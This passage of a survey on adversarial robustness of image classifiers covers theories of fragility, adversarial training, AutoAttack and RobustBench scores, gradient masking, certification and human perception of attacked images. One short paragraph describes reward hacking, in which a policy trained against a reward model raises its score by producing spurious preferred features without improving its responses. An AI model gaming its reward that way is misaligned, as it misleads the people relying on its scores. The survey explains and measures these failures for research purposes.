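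Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that adversarial training changed superposition, so it remains open whether reducing superposition would make a real image classifier more robust. To explain the relabelling result, superposition would also have to produce similar overlaps between features in different networks.

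The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training discards non-robust features because an attacker can flip them and because they interfere more with other features. Dropping them leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

### The data needed for robustness

A network might also be fragile because its training set is too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a task with two classes and d coordinates. In the simplest case, each coordinate has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). The noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but a classifier that combines all the coordinates can reach 99% natural accuracy from one training example, using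 that example's coordinates, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear score.

These weights contain the example's noise. On a new input the noise mostly cancels, but an attacker can make it add up by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight, as in the linear case above. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. To keep the attacker's effect smaller than the real difference between the classes, n has to grow in proportion to ε²√d, where ε is the attacker's budget and d is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

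Schmidt and his co-authors prove that no algorithm can avoid this need for extra data. Up to a factor of log d, any method with fewer examples has a robust accuracy of around 50%, no better than guessing. The result depends on the data, however. In a second task, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes small changes, so no extra data is needed. Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve there. In experiments on MNIST, rounding pixel values also greatly reduced the data needed.

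Results on CIFAR-10 also fit the explanation. An adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy on test images fell from about 87% without an attack to 47% with one. More training data should therefore improve robustness, a prediction that can be tested with scaling laws for adversarial training.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

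More data would not help on every task. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

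With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature that far against the label. This shifts the mean to −0.03 times the label and cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate with or without an attack.

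No way of combining the features avoids this problem. To be more than 95% accurate, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, because the strong one is usually wrong in those cases. The attack makes ordinary inputs look exactly like those cases. Tsipras and his co-authors prove that robust accuracy is at most 19 times the natural error rate. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% natural accuracy can have at most 76%. These limits hold even with unlimited data and computing power.

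It is uncertain whether real photographs resemble this task. People recognise most of them despite small pixel changes, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and his co-authors reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features. Their experiments are consistent with a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training reduced natural accuracy on the full datasets they tested, although it raised natural accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce. Ilyas and his co-authors describe a similar artificial task that has a perfectly accurate and robust classifier, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. A loss of accuracy in one experiment therefore can't show that the task itself forces a trade-off.

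### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence trains the network directly on the adversarial risk defined earlier. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which training minimises the adversarial risk over the weights, and that risk contains a maximum over the attacker's changes. The inner loop attacks the current network, and the outer loop trains the network to resist that attack. For CIFAR-10, one round works as follows.

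1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with seven steps of PGD, using a budget of 8 brightness steps and a step size of 2.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
3. Update the weights to lower that loss, then attack the next batch from scratch.

Step 2 ignores how the best attack changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this change if the loss is smooth and the attack is the worst possible. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in the experiments.

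Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every update, so training takes about eight times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than ten times, although they cite later methods that need little more computation than ordinary training. Training against an attack that takes less computation can also fail to protect against stronger attacks. When Mądry and his co-authors trained networks against one-step FGSM with a large perturbation budget, the networks became robust to those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

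Robustness also takes a larger network, because the decision boundary has to go around a region of allowed changes for each image. Small MNIST networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained against PGD attacks.

Zhang and his co-authors designed a loss called TRADES that makes the balance between accuracy and robustness adjustable:

TRADES loss = loss(f(x), y) + w × max over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′)).

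The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary images. The second penalises a change in the prediction when an attacker moves the image from x to x′. Because the second term compares two predictions, developers can also apply it to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that measures the change in prediction with KL divergence. The weight w, written as 1/λ in the original paper, sets the importance of robustness. The table shows the effect of w on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured against a twenty-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031.

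| Weight w | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising w from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers natural accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by another 6 points and lowers natural accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising w from 0.1 to 5 increases robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowers natural accuracy by only 0.25 points. The amount of natural accuracy lost for robustness therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

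TRADES also achieved higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training in a direct comparison. With a larger network and w set to 6, it reached 84.9% natural and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the network from Mądry and his co-authors reached 87.3% and 47.0%.

### The measured cost

Papers on robust classifiers usually report natural and robust accuracy without saying how accurate a comparable ordinary network would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the gap in natural accuracy for 186 robust models across four settings, all taken from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. It compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, and with the most accurate ordinary model on record for the dataset. In the table below, accuracies are averages and gaps are in percentage points of natural accuracy.

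| Setting | Robust models | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched model | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

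On ImageNet, where each robust network is exactly matched with an ordinary one, the ordinary networks misclassify an average of 18.4% of unmodified images and the robust ones 26.9%. A user who never faces an attack would therefore see about 46% more mistakes with a robust network.

The matched comparison is the better estimate of how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, since the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and sometimes in training data. But about half of the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one, and the exact matches on CIFAR-100 give a smaller gap. Other choices probably make the estimate too low, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ setting used extra training data, and the ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe although better ones exist.

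Averages over a leaderboard include many early or weak models, but the ten most robust models in each setting still trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 5.7 with the ℓ2 budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Only two robust models in the collection beat their matched ordinary network, both by 0.4 points or less. The newest model dates from 2024, so the figures don't cover more recent methods.

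### How much better training could change

If non-robust features cause most of the fragility, then it results from the training objective, which developers can change. They may still lose accuracy, because those features help on ordinary images. If superposition is a cause, fragility also depends partly on training and network design. A shortage of data is harder to fix because no algorithm can make up for it, but the shortage is not permanent.

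The geometric results for spheres and noisy images show that a classifier can be much more robust only if it makes far fewer errors. Of these cases, high accuracy rules out robustness only in the task that Tsipras et al. constructed, and nobody has shown that photographs share that task's structure.

Progress over time suggests that at least part of the loss of natural accuracy is avoidable. In Bunzel's data, robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average natural accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap was 14 points. Some of this gain comes from newer architectures rather than better robust training. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the most robust model has 93.6% natural accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, both well above the early TRADES result.

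The feature-based explanation applies most directly to reward models. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts which response people chose, whether or not that feature made the response better. A policy trained against that reward model can then raise its score by producing more of such a feature without improving the response.

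## Measuring the robustness of image classifiers

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because testers can run only existing attacks, which may miss errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, but confirming it requires showing that no attack can succeed.

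The choice of attack can change the score a lot. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives these results for a defended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4% |
| FGSM, one step | 60.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 52.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.1% |
| Best of the above for each image | 49.7% |
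| AutoAttack | 48.1% |

The combined score is lower than the score for any single attack because the attacks fail on different images. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points.

Slowing attacks down doesn't make a classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that if it takes ten seconds to find an error in one network and one second in another, the first network is no more robust than the second.

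### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD use the gradient to find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A defence can make the gradient useless for this search without removing those errors, which is called gradient masking.

Take the earlier photograph with scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and suppose the network multiplies all its scores by 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same for every possible image, so natural and robust accuracy stay the same too. But the softmax now gives "dog" a probability of about e^(−1,000), which a computer rounds to zero, and "cat" a probability of exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

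(p(cat) − 1) × ∇z(cat) + p(dog) × ∇z(dog) + p(fox) × ∇z(fox),

where p is a class's probability and ∇z is the gradient of its score. All three terms are zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so the image never leaves its starting point and the tester records a failed attack.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero for almost every pixel value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant changed none of the predicted labels but gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

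Other defences mask gradients through their design. Athalye and his co-authors describe three ways this happens and an attack for each.

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or the network. One gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.
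- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a loop that cleans up an image before classifying it. The attacker can search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so avoid computing a gradient through it.

### Published defences that failed

Athalye and his co-authors applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine had reported robustness against attackers with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported scores.

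One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and his co-authors replaced the jumps between levels with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained adversarially without the encoding reached 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to find many errors.

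The original results already contained a clue. Images optimised against a different network had reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under an attack with full access. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Athalye and his co-authors list this among four warning signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks. A multi-step attack should be stronger, so it is probably getting stuck.
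- Attacks without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change falls short of 100% success. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.

Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they caution that the list may not cover every case.

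Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen for variety rather than at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they made the selection before they knew the results, and they reported all thirteen.

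One of these defences, *k*-winners-take-all, keeps only the *k* largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any point describes only a minute region around it. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and his co-authors averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

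Another defence tried to detect attacked images by adding random noise to each image and rejecting it if the class scores shifted in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and his co-authors optimised the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. With one source of noise, the detector caught only 17% of these attacks. When they also averaged over the noise during the optimisation, it caught none, and the classifier gave the wrong label every time. The defence had relied on standard attacks leaving an image either unusually close to the decision boundary or with unusually high confidence in the wrong label, and an attacker who knows about the test can avoid both.

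Some of the original tests relied on transfer attacks, which use images optimised against a separate network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and his co-authors conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This makes it hard to compare hundreds of models, since an expert would have to study each one.

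### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without adjusting settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks.

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped. This catches errors that ordinary PGD misses because of a poorly chosen step size.
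2. **Auto-PGD with a loss based on score ratios** catches errors hidden by very large scores, as in the cat example.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. It can find nearby errors in cases where following the loss leads elsewhere.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. This catches errors that masked gradients conceal.

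The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores before the softmax. For a correctly labelled image, the basic version is

DLR = −(highest score − second score) / (highest score − third score).

For the cat photograph, this is −(2.0 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it. The attack pushes the value up towards zero, where the top two classes tie. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time.

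The new loss lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Across 43 defended models, the best general setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Auto-PGD reduced this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Nearly all scored lower than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. Some researchers had overestimated robustness despite trying to follow published guidelines for testing.

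AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One *k*-winners-take-all network had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it further to 7.4%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used this case to design an automatic warning. AutoAttack now flags a result if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since that suggests masked gradients.

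### RobustBench and current scores

RobustBench, the public leaderboard behind the accuracy comparisons in the previous section, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. To make a standard test reliable, it excludes three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero;
- those that use randomness when classifying an image;
- those that run an optimisation loop for each image.

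Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. A new RobustBench entry also needs a public paper and, except for temporary listings, the network's weights, so that the organisers can run the test themselves. The organisers invite adaptive attacks from outside researchers and list the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score that any attack has produced.

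The table shows the most robust model in each setting, as Bunzel recorded in July 2026. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 |
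| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the network mislabels about 6 in 100 ordinary images and 25 in 100 attacked ones. The ImageNet figures are for half that budget, so the smaller difference there doesn't mean ImageNet is easier.

All four leaders date from 2024 and use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The best CIFAR-10 entry in early 2021 had 92.23% natural and 66.56% robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rose by almost 9 points in about three years, while natural accuracy rose slightly. This progress took a great deal of data and computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but one adversarial training run used 300 million different images, most of them synthetic, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu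 and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and cites a scaling analysis which found that more computation alone is unlikely to bring current methods to human-level robustness.

Without using adversarial training, Habibi and colleagues train a network of coupled oscillators, which pull one another towards a consistent state. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, above the RobustBench leaderboard's 75.28%. However, the oscillators start in random states, so RobustBench's rules exclude the network, and its score comes from a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. Habibi and colleagues say the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

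Such tests may also work less well on randomised defences. The same type of test gave 71.29% for DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial changes before classification. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. This doesn't show that the oscillator network would fail in the same way, and Habibi and his co-authors did run further checks for masking. But 76.63% is less reliable as an upper bound than a score for a network without randomness, and it is too early to call it the new record.

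An average score can also hide low robustness on individual classes. Croce and his co-authors found that robust accuracy varied widely between the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It usually followed natural accuracy, but accuracy on "deer" fell much more under ℓ∞ attacks than its natural accuracy would suggest. A user who cares about one class therefore needs the robust accuracy for that class.

### Certified accuracy

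Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the label the classifier gives a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a certificate. For the same classifier and threat model, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

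Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a network trained on noisy images. To classify a new image, they add Gaussian noise to many copies of it, label each copy with the network, and return the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

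Suppose the most common label has probability p₁ on noisy copies and the runner-up has probability p₂. If the noise has standard deviation σ for each pixel value, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For example, let σ be 0.5, and let the network label 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

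R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The rule for linear classifiers that Ford and colleagues applied to noisy images gives the same distance, 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Moving the image that far puts it on the decision boundary, where "cat" and "dog" each get half the copies. The rule is only approximate for an ordinary neural network, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it gives a guaranteed minimum distance for the smoothed classifier. Whatever the underlying network, an image with a 90% majority must move at least as far as in the linear case to lose it.

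The tester doesn't know p₁ exactly, so has to estimate it by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99993. With σ at 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.91, the largest possible for any image with that many samples. More noise would raise this limit but make the images harder to recognise. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because it depends on a random sample.

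In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. This is a much smaller set of changes than the ImageNet leaderboard allows. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each by about a third of a brightness step. The leaderboard's attacker can move every value by four steps, for a total ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. The 49% therefore can't be used as a lower bound to compare with the leaderboard's 62.12%.

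Certificates also often underestimate robustness significantly, according to Croce et al., especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. RobustBench therefore reports only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A low certified score may mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the proof method is weak. The software that computes certificates can also contain bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed some in three established verification programs.

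### Attacks that training did not cover

Both kinds of score apply only to the threat model used in the test, and a small change to that threat model can lower them sharply. The simplest change is a larger budget. Athalye and his colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of more than 70% with a budget of 0.015 and 47% with a budget of 0.031. Doubling the budget therefore lowered accuracy by more than 23 points, even though the network was trained with the larger budget.

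A classifier trained to resist attacks under one norm can still be vulnerable under another. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 can change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as calculated earlier. The same budget is enough to turn one black pixel white, which changes three colour values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 includes changes like the first but not the second. Athalye et al. cite evidence that such training gives only limited protection under other distance measures.

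One way to test robustness is to attack each image under several norms and count it as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. A model can therefore have good average robustness and still be weak under one norm, which an attacker can choose to use.

The gap can grow when researchers test more types of attack. *MultiRobustBench*, which Talluri reviews, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. In a task with ten equally common classes, a program that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack that preserves the correct answer. An attacker can push a sophisticated classifier's accuracy below that by searching for its particular errors.

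Some robustness carries over to new images. Croce et al. ran AutoAttack on altered versions of CIFAR-10, including corrupted images and images from other sources. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test set tended to have higher robust accuracy on these too. But the attack and budget stayed the same, so this is not evidence that robustness carries over to new attacks.

Developers can add an attack to the training set once they know about it. Talluri describes a 2025 method that keeps training a model as new attacks appear and helps it retain robustness to earlier ones. The method worked in tests with over 100 combinations of attacks, all drawn from a fixed list, but it offers no guarantee against types of attack the model wasn't trained on.

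## When the attack changes the right answer

Robust accuracy assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. Most small changes don't, but a strong attack on a robust classifier sometimes alters what the image shows, so the original label may no longer be correct.

### Labels that change within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of failure. They write O(x) for the correct label of an image x, which in practice is the label that a panel of people gives it. For a change from x to x* within the budget, the failures are:

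- sensitivity: the correct label stays the same, O(x*) = O(x), but the classifier's answer changes;
- invariance: the correct label changes to another class, O(x*) ≠ O(x), but the classifier's answer stays the same.

Robust accuracy compares a classifier's predictions on perturbed inputs with the original labels, so it detects when a prediction changes but the right answer doesn't. It misses invariance failures, where the right answer changes but the prediction stays the same. Counting these as successes makes the score too high. It also counts a classifier as wrong for correctly following a changed label, which makes the score too low.

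Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. An automated procedure moved 100 digits towards similar-looking digits of another class within that limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with 40 human raters on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people now read as a different digit.

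Training against larger changes made this worse, and even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network. The experiment covers only MNIST, where a budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, far more than the 8 usual for photographs.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is hard. An ℓ2 change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes as it is to construct a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

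### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

By early 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, and researchers didn't know whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, approached the question with scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from the size of a network and the amount of training data. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For synthetic images as good as real ones, one of their fitted formulas is

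loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the loss is the TRADES loss described earlier. Ten times as many weights would shrink the first term by 42%, and ten times as many images would shrink the second by 41%. The third never shrinks. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

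With unlimited weights and images, the formulas predict a loss of 0.48 and an accuracy of 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90%. With images only as good as those from the best generator in the study, they predict a plateau of about 84%.

The scaling laws also showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights scored almost a percentage point higher than an earlier one with 267 million. The best network in the study reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was a record at the time. The record is now 75.28%.

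Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available. This is hundreds of millions of times more than their best network needed, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes 2024 training methods, and a better method could need far less compute.

### The missing ten per cent

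To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

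An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

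Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they explain most of the missing 10%, but not all of it. The images that clearly show a different class make up less than 3%. The people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images without any attack, so some of their errors come from hard or blurry photographs. The attack targeted the network, so the 90% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The sample was only three colleagues, and the match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau could be a coincidence.

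Later work supports the narrower claim that an attack within a standard budget can change what people see. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, attacked a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. With changes of at most 8/255, one attack turned the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same wrong answers. Fort co-developed the defence, and the two images were selected, so the demonstration can't show how common such cases are.

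The note also documents the opposite mistake, in which an attack exceeded its perturbation limit. An earlier evaluation had reduced the defence's accuracy to near zero, but each of its 20 rounds started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence.

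In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected over 80% of images with changes of 8/255, the usual budget. Someone can notice that a picture of a horse was altered and still see a horse, so a visible change doesn't necessarily change the right answer.

### How attacks affect people

A fair comparison needs a human baseline on attacked images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When the changes were computed using an ordinary network, people's answers hardly changed. When they were computed using an adversarially trained network and had an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Changes aimed at a particular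 category led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

A change of size 30 is about five times the largest ℓ2 distance that the ImageNet leaderboard's budget allows, so these results don't show that 90% of the leaderboard's images are invalid. It also took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as much as the network. Longer viewing made little difference, at least up to 800 milliseconds. The nine-way choice is a limitation because people who saw parts of two animals, or nothing recognisable, still had to pick one of the nine options.

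Much smaller changes still affect people, but much less. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that with a budget of 2 brightness steps, people chose the answer favoured by the attack on 52% of trials, while a neural network attacked without access to its weights did so on 85.3%.

### Fooling images

A classifier can also give a confident label to an image that shows nothing recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved such fooling images by altering images at random, keeping any version that raised a network's confidence in some class, and repeating the process. One method changed pixels independently and produced images like television static, while the other computed each pixel from a formula based on its position and produced regular patterns.

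On MNIST, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 rounds, with images that look nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the static had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because an ordinary classifier learns only to tell classes apart. It divides all possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that contains photographs of starfish. An image deep inside the assigned region can get a confident label even if it looks nothing like a photograph. One evolved starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, which was enough to separate it from the other classes.

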